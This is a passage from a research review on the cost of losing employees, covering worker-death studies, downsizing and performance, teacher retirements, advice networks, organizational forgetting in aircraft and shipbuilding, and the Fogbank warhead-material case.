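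The cost also seems to depend on the local labor market. In the fitted model, it is about twice as high where few people nearby do the same kind of work. The pay differences behind that result are not statistically significant in the 2024 version, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the twofold estimate.

Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so they cannot say whether the firms' output fell. They cite Adam Isen's 2013 study of worker deaths in the United States, in which he found that revenue fell by more than labor costs. He concluded that workers earned 15 to 25 percent less than they added to revenue. On that evidence, losing a typical worker leaves a firm worse off, at least for a time, even though it no longer pays the salary.

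### People whose work depended on the person who died

Pay rose by an average of €224 in the first year for coworkers in the same broad occupation as the dead person, and by €152 for those in other occupations. A coworker who can take over part of the missing work becomes more useful to the firm, while one who relied on that work may become less useful, as the sales staff of a small machine maker might if its only design engineer died.

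The 2022 results fit this account. When a worker in a highly specialized occupation died, coworkers in the same occupation earned about €322 more the next year, and those in other occupations earned about €364 less. Both effects are statistically significant. Jäger and Heining also estimated losses for coworkers in other occupations after the death of a manager or a highly educated worker, but those estimates were less precise. The estimated loss after a manager's death, €137, could easily be due to chance.

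The 2024 revision gives this finding less prominence. It still reports negative estimates for coworkers in other occupations but no longer includes them in the abstract, and Jäger and colleagues warn that the margins of error for managers are wide. Their model with two kinds of worker also suggests that, on average, people in different occupations can replace one another quite easily. Complementarity is therefore unlikely to explain much of the loss when an ordinary employee leaves a small firm. The evidence for it comes from specialists, who are a minority of workers, and too few of them died to support definite conclusions.

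If the effect is real, departments that relied on a specialist would seem to have become worse at their jobs once she had gone.

### Knowledge that two people share

Wages in a small firm cannot show whether a lost skill belonged to one person or to a partnership, but patents can help because they name everyone who worked on an invention. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2015), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked US patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor with the same year of birth and the same number of patent applications, and compared the later careers of about 14,000 people who had patented with the inventors who died and about 13,000 who had patented with the living ones.

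Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent count, weighted by later citations, was 15 percent lower. The decline was gradual, whereas an interrupted project would have hurt them mostly in the first year or two, so the survivors seem to have lost something they would have gone on using.

Jaravel and colleagues tested several other explanations for the decline. To check whether the death had disrupted the whole firm, they looked at inventors who had worked for the same employer as the dead person but had never patented with them. To check whether it had damaged a wider professional network, they followed inventors who had worked with a co-inventor of the dead person but never with that person directly. They concluded that neither disruption of the firm nor damage to the network explained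 the decline. The results also did not depend on a few brilliant inventors whose colleagues had relied on their ideas.

How closely the surviving inventor had worked with the one who died predicted the size of the loss. The fall in patents was also much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues excluded the pair's joint patents, so most of the loss consisted of inventions the two would have made together.

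Jaravel, Petkova and Bell call what is lost when an inventor's collaborator dies *team-specific capital*, meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within that collaboration. The term is broader than tacit knowledge, since two people may work well together simply because their temperaments or abilities fit, and that fit is also lost. In the published version (2018), they report that most of the value came from experience, which makes a collaboration more productive the longer it lasts. This makes team-specific capital more like the transactive memory of the radio-assembly groups, although nobody tested these inventors' knowledge of who knew what.

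### When the employer fills the gap

The US study measures what inventors lose, and their employers may lose less. Poege and colleagues repeated the analysis with 845 deaths among inventors in Germany. Overall, the surviving co-inventors filed about 2 percent fewer patents a year over the next five years, roughly a third of the US effect over the same period. Co-inventors who worked for a different employer filed about 5 percent fewer, while those at the dead inventor's own workplace showed no decline.

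Poege and colleagues suggest that the employer made up for the loss. A company that needs to continue a project depends more on the people who already understand it, so they can ask for a bigger budget, more freedom or a better job. The survivors' careers fit this explanation. Survivors at the same workplace were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave, and these changes came before any difference in patents appeared. Departures fell most among those who had done a large share of their inventing with the dead person, so they were the most natural replacements.

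This is some of the best evidence that an organization can absorb the loss of a skilled person, but it has limits. The estimate for the same workplace is close to zero, but its margin of error includes a fall of about 2.5 percent. Poege and colleagues did not observe budgets or working conditions, so the extra support is an inference. If the company did provide it, it took money and attention from something else, and patent counts do not measure that loss. The remedy also requires that close colleagues remain.

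### The first employees of a startup

*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) is the best source on revenue. It used census records to find about 25,000 American startups in which a member of the original team died at 60 or younger within six years of launch. The study compared each one with a startup of the same age in the same state and industry, with a team of similar size and age.

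They defined founders as the top earners present from the start, plus the owner if the business was a sole proprietorship. They called everyone else who worked there in the first year an *early joiner*. These were mostly ordinary employees, and very few can have been owners.

An early joiner's death reduced both employment and revenue by about 6 percent over the next five years, and the firms had not caught up after ten. A founder's death did more damage, largely because it put some firms out of business. Startups that lost a founder were about 26 percent more likely to close within a year, while those that lost an early joiner were 2 percent more likely to. Among firms that survived, employment fell by 6.9 percent after a founder's death and by 3.5 percent after an early joiner's.

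One death in a firm of 16 people removes about 6 percent of the staff, so a fall of 6 percent is not surprising in itself. It is harder to explain why the firms did not recover, since they were free to hire. Choi and colleagues attribute this to *organization capital*, the norms, routines and tacit knowledge that distinguish one firm from another. They think early employees create this capital and carry it with them.

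Another possibility is that a young company that misses a chance to grow may stay smaller for years even if it has lost no knowledge. Choi and colleagues partly address this by examining deaths among employees who joined in a startup's second year. These deaths also interrupted the firm's work, but the damage disappeared within two to three years, which matches the quick recovery of headcount in the small German firms. The contrast with first-year employees suggests that people who are there while a firm works out how to operate gain knowledge that later recruits lack. It does not prove this, because first-year and second-year employees may do different jobs.

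The finding about second-year joiners may be more relevant to an established company. It indicates that many employees can be replaced within a few years, and that severe and lasting losses come mainly from the departure of particular people. Job titles and pay would not necessarily identify these people, since the early joiners were not their firms' highest earners.

### Ordinary turnover in hospitals and stores

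Deaths are rare, and most organizations lose people through resignations, transfers and retirement. Studies of this ordinary turnover provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than studies of deaths, but they let researchers observe the work more directly.

Ann Bartel and colleagues studied nursing units in a large hospital system in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (2014). Patients did better on units whose nurses had more education and more experience of that unit. When experienced nurses left, results worsened by more than the change in the unit's average skill and experience could explain. Adding new nurses and using temporary contract staff had similar effects. A unit can therefore do worse after a change of members even if the replacements look equally qualified, as one would expect if part of its knowledge lies in how the members work together. However, nurses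 choose when to leave, and growing problems on a unit could both drive them out and harm its patients.

For *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman followed the US stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But this relationship held mainly in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures. Higher turnover did not reduce performance where managers insisted on the procedures.

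Written procedures can evidently preserve much of the knowledge a store needs if employees habitually follow them. Ton and Huckman limit this conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. A procedure for restocking shelves covers nearly every case, whereas the repair depot's veteran was useful for faults that the standard test missed. The managers who enforced procedures may also have been better in other ways, which could have helped protect their stores.

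### People whom a firm chooses to cut

Death occurs regardless of how useful a worker is, so these studies estimate the effect of losing a typical worker of a given kind. They do not measure what happens when a firm chooses whom to lose. A manager who knows the work well can pick people whose departure will do less harm than a typical worker's. Vandenberghe (2025), in *Productivity Labour Adjustment Costs*, notes that turnover can raise productivity if more productive workers replace less productive ones. But a manager who relies on a poor measure, such as the depot's repair counts, can do worse than choosing at random. The evidence from deaths cannot show which outcome is more common.

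Replacement cost is also the wrong measure for a job that the firm no longer needs. If demand has fallen permanently or a new machine does the work, the firm doesn't have to pay to replace what the person contributed. But a firm may recover more slowly from a cut than the German firms did from a death. Those firms hired replacements and raised pay to keep the remaining staff, while a company that is cutting costs may do neither.

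When a departure is planned, unlike a sudden death, the firm can arrange a handover and may be able to telephone the person afterwards. How much this helps depends on the kind of knowledge involved and on whether someone who has just lost her job wants to cooperate. She may also take what she knows to a competitor. Jäger and Heining mention a related risk, that employees who leave for another firm may recruit their former colleagues.

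The estimates also concern one loss at a time. Jäger and Heining excluded firms in which several workers died in the same year, and Choi and colleagues kept only startups with a single death on the original team. Multiplying the cost of one departure by the number of people in a planned cut is therefore a guess. The revised German model does not justify it, even though doubling the rate of hiring in that model raises the cost of the last recruit by only about 4 percent. The model treats the workers in a firm as interchangeable, so it cannot represent a cut that removes an expert together with the only colleague who could have taken over from her.

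## What large staff cuts do to performance and organizational memory

Researchers have studied large staff cuts directly for about forty years, so nobody has to estimate their effect by multiplying the cost of one departure. Most studies use company accounts or share prices. On average, companies perform slightly worse after a cut. But the results vary widely, and companies often cut staff because they are already in trouble, so the average does not show how much harm the cuts themselves did.

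### The financial record

Steel and House (2024), in *Short-term pain for long-term gain?*, combined 905 correlations from 114 studies of downsizing and financial performance. They counted only layoffs, not resignations or dismissals for cause. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that downsizing is associated with worse performance. Earlier statistical summaries of this research had mostly examined the stock market's reaction within about a day of an announcement. Steel and House also tracked accounting measures, such as return on assets and profit margin, for two or more years before and after a cut.

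The table shows their results for the accounting measures. An asterisk marks a correlation that chance is unlikely to explain.

| When the studies measured performance | Companies that cut staff, compared with companies that did not | Companies that cut staff, compared with their own results at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more years before the cut | −0.16* | −0.05 |
| One to two years before | −0.09 | −0.11 |
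| The year of the cut | −0.17* | −0.25* |
| One to two years after | −0.10* | −0.02 |
| Two or more years after | −0.07 | −0.12* |

Two or more years after a cut, companies were on average less profitable than before. They were also still slightly behind companies that had not cut staff, though chance could explain that gap. These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation in performance. The effects also vary widely. Across all the financial measures taken after a cut, Steel and House estimate that the true correlations within companies mostly lie between −0.44 and 0.36, so some cuts came before large improvements.

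Share prices fell slightly on the day of the announcement and the day after, and Steel and House detected no effect beyond that. Investors seem to have reacted to the reason for the cut, since the correlation around the announcement was −0.23 when the company was responding to a decline and 0.10 when it was not.

The reasons for cutting staff have changed over the decades. In the 1980s, companies that downsized had been doing much worse than others. The correlation between earlier performance and downsizing was −0.32, the largest in the analysis. In the 1990s, when management consultants promoted leaner companies, Steel and House found no reliable link between the two. In the 2000s, companies again tended to cut staff after their own results declined. The evidence for recent years is thin because the typical study's data were about ten years old when it was published.

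An earlier review, *Causes and effects of employee downsizing* (Datta, Guthrie and colleagues, 2010), found conflicting results in the research, as well as theoretical and methodological problems. Steel and House note that one of its criticisms was that studies measured performance at very different times before and after a cut.

Older surveys of managers are more uniformly discouraging. Chiravuri and Ambrose (2002), in *A Theoretical Examination of Organizational Downsizing*, quote figures that Wayne Cascio reported in 1993: only 46 percent of companies had succeeded in reducing their expenses over time, partly because in four cases out of five managers had to replace some of the people they had dismissed. This suggests that many cuts removed people whose work was still necessary. But a survey limited to companies that downsized cannot show whether similar companies that kept their staff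 did any better.

### Which companies lost most

If lost knowledge is part of the problem, cuts should do more damage where a company depends heavily on what its people know. In *Dumb and Dumber* (2008), Guthrie and Datta tested how the effect of cuts varied among American manufacturers in different industries. After allowing for each firm's earlier performance, they found lower profitability after a cut. The drop was larger in industries that were growing, spent heavily on research and development, or used relatively little capital equipment.

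These results are consistent with a loss of knowledge. Research depends on experience that is hard to write down, and a firm with little machinery has fewer places to keep know-how outside its staff. The result for growing industries makes weak industry-wide demand a less likely explanation. But low morale could produce the same pattern, since discouraged researchers may do more damage to a firm's prospects than discouraged machine operators.

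Cappelli (2000), in *Examining the Incidence of Downsizing and Its Effect on Establishment Performance*, separated staff cuts that followed a shortfall in demand from cuts that managers made to improve efficiency, and called only the second kind "downsizing." Downsizing reduced labor costs per employee, but it also reduced sales per employee.

When sales per employee fall after staff cuts, sales have shrunk by a larger proportion than the staff. For example, a firm with 100 employees and $10 million in annual sales sells $100,000 per employee. If it dismisses ten people, that figure falls only if total sales drop below $9 million. Lower labor costs per employee could mean that the people who left were better paid than average, and perhaps more experienced, but lower pay for those who stayed would have the same effect.

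In Cappelli's data, cuts associated with excess capacity did somewhat better on sales per employee than other cuts, as one would expect if they removed people who did not have enough work. But Cappelli was surprised to find that excess capacity did not necessarily predict job losses. Some establishments made cuts without having spare capacity, while others that had it kept their staff.

### Companies that were already in trouble

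The main difficulty in interpreting any of these results is *selection*. Companies that cut staff differ from other companies in ways that affect their later performance.

Suppose a company's profit margin falls from 8 percent to 5 percent, the company cuts its staff, and a year later the margin is 4 percent. A competitor that made no cuts has earned 8 percent throughout. The gap between them is now four points, but three of those points were there before the cut. The cut may not have caused the last one-point drop either. It lowered the margin by one point if the margin would otherwise have stayed at 5 percent, but if falling orders would otherwise have pushed the margin down to 2 percent, the cut left it two points higher.

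The Steel and House figures show the same problem. Two or more years before the cuts, companies that later downsized were already behind other companies, with a correlation of −0.16 between downsizing and performance. One to two years after the cuts, the correlation was −0.10. Anyone who looked only at the later figure might blame the cuts for a gap that had been larger before them. The narrowing does not prove that the cuts helped, because the figures for different periods came from different studies, and companies often recover somewhat after a bad year anyway.

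Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but it cannot show what would have happened without the cut. Steel and House also divided the studies by motive. The correlation between staff cuts and later performance was −0.16 for companies that cut in response to a decline and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for companies that had not been declining. Much of the average deterioration therefore occurred in companies that were already in difficulty. The division is imperfect because Steel and House had to judge motives from the descriptions in the original studies.

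Guthrie and Datta controlled for earlier performance to address selection, and they still found that profitability fell. That control may not be enough, because two firms with the same profit last year may be heading in opposite directions. Cascio, Chatrath and Christie-David, who studied companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1980 to 2016, explain in HR Magazine that the trend over the previous two years also helps to predict a company's later performance. They also found that managers' expectations influence decisions to cut staff. A manager may know that a major customer is about to leave, which no control for past profits can capture.

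Selection also affects their comparison of stock market returns. Companies that laid people off without trying other measures had returns of 7.49 percent over the next two years, compared with 45.08 percent for companies that kept staff for longer and turned to measures such as furloughs, pay cuts or asset sales. But companies that can delay layoffs are probably in better shape to begin with, so the difference of almost 38 points is not an estimate of how much early layoffs reduced returns.

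A bias in the opposite direction arises because researchers can measure profits only at companies that still exist, and some studies have found that companies are more likely to go bankrupt after downsizing. If the cuts contributed to those failures, Steel and House's averages understate the damage.

### When a tenth of the teachers left

A better way to deal with selection is to study a large loss of experienced staff that was unrelated to the organization's performance, as happened in Illinois public schools. The state offered teachers aged 50 or over a generous early pension if they retired at the end of the 1992–93 or 1993–94 school year. The schools lost 10 percent of their teachers in two years, most of them experienced. Among teachers with 30 to 34 years of experience, the share leaving each year rose from 11 to 37 percent.

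Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim (2013), in *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement*, used this offer to study how teacher retirements affected pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8. They compared schools by how many teachers with at least 15 years of experience each had before the offer, because the number who actually left might depend on how a school was doing. Schools with more of these teachers stood to lose more staff. Their test scores had followed the same trend as those of other schools until the offer, so a later difference could reasonably be attributed to the retirements.

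Test scores did not fall. For each additional experienced teacher a school had employed before the offer, average scores rose very slightly, by between 0.003 and about 0.01 standard deviations. The main estimate for math rules out a fall of more than 0.0035 standard deviations. The results changed little when Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim left out Chicago, where many records were incomplete. The published version (2014) also concludes that the program did not reduce test scores.

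This is surprising because the typical retiring teacher had 27 years of experience and the typical replacement had less than three. Earlier research had found that new teachers' pupils score 0.07 to 0.13 standard deviations lower in math. Smaller classes do not explain the result, since the number of pupils per teacher hardly changed. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim suspect that the teachers who took the offer were less effective than their replacements or the colleagues who stayed. Someone who is tired of teaching has more reason to accept an early pension, and may also teach less well. However, their study had no direct measure of individual teachers' effectiveness, and two earlier studies had found that better and worse teachers responded similarly to pension incentives.

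In the Illinois program, the teachers chose to leave and the schools largely replaced them, so it was not downsizing in the strict sense. This makes it more useful for studying the loss of knowledge, because the schools lost a great deal of experience without the layoffs, falling demand or heavier workloads that usually accompany a cut. If losing long-serving staff always did serious damage, that damage should have appeared in these schools.

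The scores are limited evidence. They cover two subjects over the first four years and may not reflect a retired teacher's knowledge of local families or her help to younger colleagues outside the tested subjects. A teacher also does much of her work in her own classroom, where she depends less on colleagues than a member of an engineering team does. The Education Commission of the States' *Can early retirement policies help protect teachers and budgets* notes that teacher turnover in general tends to harm pupils' achievement, through disruption and the loss of institutional knowledge. But evidence on ordinary turnover is open to the selection problem, because teachers may leave schools where results are already getting worse.

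### Links between the people who stay

Organizational memory depends partly on who talks to whom, and a large staff cut removes a greater share of the possible links between colleagues than of the staff. The 20 technicians at the repair depot form 190 pairs. If the company dismisses four of them, the remaining 16 form 120 pairs, so a 20 percent cut removes 37 percent of the possible links. Most of the lost pairs may never have exchanged anything important, but head office has no record of which ones did.

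Some of these links help a company develop new products. McCabe's *Downsizing, not downgrading* describes research by Deborah Dougherty and Edward Bowman, who interviewed 106 employees at 12 large companies about how innovations succeeded or failed as the companies shed staff. They found that middle managers knew ways to get work done that were not on any official chart. An engineer, for example, might try out an idea on someone from marketing in the cafeteria and win the support of a department he had no formal reason to approach. Middle managers held 5 to 8 percent of jobs but accounted for 18 percent of job losses between 1989 and 1991. The interviews show how such links help a project along, but not how many new products the companies lost or whether similar companies that made no cuts did better.

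A cut can also break the link between two people who both keep their jobs. Suppose a depot technician takes every strange noise to a veteran colleague, who sometimes checks with a parts store clerk who used to repair the same model. When the veteran leaves, the clerk still has that knowledge, but the technician doesn't know to ask for it. The depot has lost part of its transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what. Links can also lapse because the remaining staff move to new jobs, have less time to answer questions, or no longer trust one another.

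Aalbers and Smit (2025), in *Advice tie reallocation under organizational downsizing*, mapped who asked whom for advice at a European IT company before and after a sudden cut. The network shrank from 50 people to 33, with 24 leaving and seven joining. Of the 106 original links, 86 disappeared. Most of these must have involved someone who left. If the leavers had been as well connected as everyone else, about 28 of the original links would have been between two people who stayed. Only 20 survived, so by this rough estimate about eight links broke between people who stayed.

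The survivors formed 60 new links, and the average person then asked 2.4 colleagues for advice, up from 2.1 before the cut. Before the cut, employees tended to seek advice from those above them in the hierarchy. Afterwards that tendency disappeared, and they turned to colleagues of the same rank. Aalbers and Smit interpret this as a sign of strained relations with management. A new link may work as well as an old one, but Aalbers and Smit did not measure the quality of the advice or how the company performed. They also studied only one cut, with no similar company for comparison.

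How layoffs affect the remaining employees depends partly on who leaves. In *Network destruction* (2000), Shah studied the survivors of layoffs at a consumer electronics firm. Survivors who lost friends became less central in the firm's network. Those who lost coworkers whose connections were much like their own ended up better placed and were more satisfied with their chances of promotion.

The improvement for those survivors may not benefit the firm. If two people link engineering with sales and one leaves, the other becomes more important because there is no longer a substitute. The firm saves a salary and information can still pass between the departments, but that may stop if the second person leaves too.

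Attempts to measure the whole loss in one organization have relied on estimates. Massingham (2005), in *Measuring the impact of knowledge loss*, studied an engineering directorate of the Royal Australian Navy that was concerned about past downsizing and an aging workforce. He scored each employee on four kinds of knowledge, using self-assessments, comments from peers and a check by supervisors. He then removed the six highest scorers, a fifth of the staff, from the database and used information about how the staff worked to identify the likely consequences. These included tasks that nobody else could do as well, lost access to outside contacts, extra work for supervisors, and the expense of recruiting and training replacements.

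This was a simulation, since nobody had actually left, and it assumed that the people lost were the worst possible ones to lose. In a 2008 article on an Australian defense organization, Massingham linked different kinds of lost knowledge to different effects. For instance, losing skilled individuals may reduce output, while losing relationships among staff may weaken organizational memory. The article is a useful guide to where a company might look for damage, but it gives no figure that another company could apply to its own cuts.

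### What separates harmless cuts from harmful ones

Steel and House tested whether a company's size, location or ownership affected how a staff cut turned out and found no substantial effect. They suggest that researchers need to look at who leaves, what work remains and how the organization's structure changes.

The effect of cuts seems to depend a good deal on whether the work is still necessary. Cappelli's establishments did better when they had excess capacity, and the repair depot with unused resources could also become more efficient without losing any knowledge. But Steel and House point out that companies need some spare capacity to innovate and adapt while keeping up their existing work. A technician with no repairs to do may not be needed, or may be the only person with time to investigate a new fault.

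It also matters how an organization decides who leaves. In Illinois, teachers decided for themselves, and they knew things about their own energy and commitment that administrators could not have learned from personnel files. But voluntary departures do not guarantee a good result, because a generous offer can also attract people with good prospects elsewhere. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim considered this a real possibility before they saw the results.

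A cut is probably safer when someone who stays has the same knowledge and connections as the person who leaves. Shah's findings suggest this, although she studied the survivors' positions and attitudes, not the firm's results. By the same reasoning, dismissing both people could do far more damage than dismissing one. Closing an entire team at once is especially likely to remove both, since teammates can often substitute for one another.

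Staff cuts that would otherwise be tolerable can become harmful when a company makes other changes at the same time. In *Innovation in the aftermath of downsizing*, Fernández-Menéndez, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) studied Spanish manufacturers and found that job cuts could even stimulate innovation. But product and marketing innovation could suffer when companies combined the cuts with new equipment, techniques and work processes. The researchers expected this because people under severe threat tend to become more rigid. Another possible reason is that new processes make some of the remaining employees' know-how obsolete after colleagues who might have helped them adjust have left.

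### How far lost knowledge explains the damage

Weak demand and earlier decline explain a large part of the poor average record of companies that downsize. These companies are often behind before they make any cuts, and the later deterioration is concentrated among those already declining. These causes do not explain everything, since Guthrie and Datta found larger falls in profitability in growing industries, and Cappelli found lower sales per employee after cuts not prompted by weak demand. Both results are associations, and neither rules out the possibility that managers made cuts because they foresaw problems that others could not.

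The effects of low morale are hard to separate from those of lost knowledge. Layoffs can lower morale, making the remaining staff less productive, and the best of them may leave for other jobs and take their knowledge with them. Low morale can also make the knowledge that remains harder to reach, for example if an expert stops answering colleagues' questions. Amabile and Conti (1999) cite earlier studies that found communication deteriorated at many levels of an organization during downsizing.

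The case for lost knowledge as a separate cause rests on several kinds of evidence that nobody has yet combined. Studies of sudden deaths show that some experienced people are expensive to replace even without layoffs. Dougherty and Bowman, Shah, and Aalbers and Smit show that cuts disrupt the connections through which people share knowledge, but they did not measure profits. Steel and House, Guthrie and Datta, and Cappelli measured financial results but not what the departing staff knew.

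The Illinois program comes closest to testing the effect of lost experience alone, and the loss did no detectable harm there. One program in one profession cannot establish the effect among engineers or product developers, but it rules out the general claim that losing many long-serving people must make an organization worse at its work. Knowledge loss is a plausible cause of harm after some cuts, particularly in research-intensive firms, but no study has yet shown that it is the main reason companies perform worse after downsizing. To show that, researchers would need to record who held which knowledge before a cut, then compare later results at companies that lost similar numbers of people but different amounts of knowledge.

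## Why the loss appears late in the accounts

A staff cut lowers the wage bill within weeks, but the cost of any lost knowledge may take years to reach the accounts. Steel and House's averages offer weak evidence of such a delay, since results were slightly worse two or more years after a cut than one to two years after. Factories offer better evidence on timing because researchers can count the labor hours that go into each ship or aircraft.

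### How a factory loses experience

*Organizational forgetting* is the decline of an organization's acquired know-how over time or through departures. Economists study it by changing the learning curve's assumption that all past output counts equally toward know-how, however long ago it was produced. The curve dates from T. P. Wright's 1936 work on aircraft. Wright noticed that each aircraft took less labor as a factory built more of them, and engineers came to expect labor per aircraft to fall by about 20 percent every time total past output doubled.

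Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used a version in which older experience counts for less:

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + output last month.

E is the factory's stock of experience, measured in units of output, and δ is the fraction it retains from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the factory loses no experience and the formula reduces to Wright's.

Suppose a plant keeps 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next (δ = 0.96) and makes four machines a month. With a stock of 100, it loses four units of experience each month and gains four. The stock stays at 100 and the hours per machine stay the same, so the plant's figures show no sign of forgetting. Benkard similarly points out that data on military aircraft, which manufacturers build at a fairly even rate, could fit either a learning rate of 20 percent with no forgetting or a rate of 25 percent with some.

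Now suppose orders fall and the plant makes only one machine a month. After a year its stock of experience is down to 71. Benkard estimates that doubling experience cuts the labor per unit by 35 to 40 percent, so each machine now takes about 24 to 29 percent more hours than before. But the plant's total hours have fallen by two thirds because it is making so few machines.

When orders recover to four a month, the extra hours per machine apply to four times as many machines. Experience also returns slowly. After a year at the old rate of output, the stock of experience is only about 82, and each machine still takes 13 to 16 percent more labor than it did before the slump. Most of the cost therefore comes after the recovery has begun.

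### Estimates from ships and airliners

Lockheed's L-1011 airliner followed roughly this course. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates of 4 to 42 a year. Labor per plane fell steadily until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. It then rose to a second peak with the 181st plane, in March 1980, when output was also at a second peak. Benkard argues that if Lockheed had merely kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest.

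Wright's learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but fits the later ones badly. Allowing for forgetting removed more than three quarters of the unexplained variation. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, which left 61 percent after a year.

The other well-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported in 1990 that the yards very quickly lost what they had learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. The monthly percentages below for both ship studies come from a summary by César Hidalgo, which kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

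| Study | Product | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 3–6% in Hidalgo's summary; possibly zero | 48–69%; possibly all |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 4% | 61% |

The estimates differ largely because nobody can observe experience directly. Researchers infer forgetting when a factory is less productive than its past output would predict, so anything else that lowers productivity can be mistaken for forgetting. A shipyard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, for instance, will need more hours even if its workers remember everything. Thompson used archival data to control for such changes in the product mix.

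The gains from experience may also be smaller than they look. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), Thompson examined Calship, one of the largest yards. As output per worker rose, the yard's capital equipment increased and the quality of its ships fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. If a formula counts gains from new equipment or hastier work as gains from experience, its estimate of the rate of forgetting is unreliable.

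Benkard met the same difficulty when studying Lockheed, which introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978. Only about 70 percent of the experience from one version carried over to the other. Once Benkard allowed for this, he found less forgetting.

Even Benkard's estimate of forgetting may be too high. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a challenge to it by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs for the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. When they added parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts to a model of that company's MD-80, the model closely matched actual costs without including any forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure. They again found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had, though it may have played some part.

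They also point out that costs on both aircraft rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is good evidence that a factory can survive a pause. But supervisors stay at work during a strike and the strikers come back afterward, while dismissed employees usually don't return.

On present evidence, 4 percent a month is a reasonable upper figure for a factory like Lockheed's, and the early shipyard estimates look much too high. None of these figures measures how fast companies lose knowledge after layoffs. Benkard's formula includes output but not staff numbers. He thinks layoffs and turnover were important, partly because the union contract let senior workers move into vacancies and displace junior colleagues in a layoff. One job opening could move people in as many as ten positions, and each then had to learn new work. But workers also forget tasks they rarely repeat,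 and his data cannot separate this forgetting from the effects of layoffs and turnover.

Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of turnover from those of skill decay, with conflicting results. Argote and her colleagues found that hiring and firing had no significant effect on the shipyards' productivity. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011), a study of ambulance companies, found that turnover contributed about twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills did.

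### Fogbank

Anyone who tracks the hours spent building each plane can see a gradual rise. When production stops altogether, there are no hours to track, and the loss of knowledge can stay hidden until someone wants the product again. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead.

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the last of the original W76 warheads dates from 1989, and the plant then closed its production facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again to extend their working lives.

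The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA no longer knew how to make the material. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

NNSA recognized the danger from the start. It planned to open a new facility by March 2005, practice in the pilot plant until then, and develop a substitute material in case both failed. The new facility opened about a year late. NNSA moved money from the pilot plant in 2003 and restored some of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident it could repeat its past work. NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier warhead program that "we did it before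 so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. Even the later date is uncertain, because the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* in May 2009 that the warhead was still in pieces at the assembly plant.

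According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, quoted by TWZ, NNSA had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new Fogbank was purer than the old. The warhead needed an impurity that was now missing, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back. The original makers apparently had not known that the impurity mattered, since the process rebuilt from their records removed it. If so, they could not have warned anyone about it in a handover note or an exit interview. Like the frame that held the laser's capacitor near its electrode, the old process did something essential that its users did not need to understand. Keeping some of the original staff might still have helped, because they could have pointed out where the new process differed from the old one.

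GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

Lost knowledge does not account for the whole sum. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the case shows bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's findings partly support this. The new facility's late start matched the program's delay almost exactly, and GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the delay if it had carried out its own plan. But NNSA needed that plan because the knowledge had been lost. In answers the Center published, NNSA acknowledged that retirements had made the task harder. It also said it had solved the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the original.

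The case also doesn't prove that closing the plant was a mistake. Spread over the 18 years from 1989 to 2007, $69 million is less than $4 million a year. Maintaining a production team and its equipment throughout could easily have cost more, although the $69 million leaves out the new facility and the disruption to the Navy. Part of the $24 million in the last row was spent on maintaining assembly technicians' skills for a year when they had no warheads to assemble, which suggests how expensive it is to preserve know-how in idle staff.

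### What keeps results up in the meantime

The remaining staff can often cover for a departed colleague for a while, because they remember some of what the colleague told them and can work out more themselves. This cover weakens if they rarely use the knowledge or if they leave too. Among the American inventors who lost a collaborator, for example, earnings and patents declined gradually over several years.

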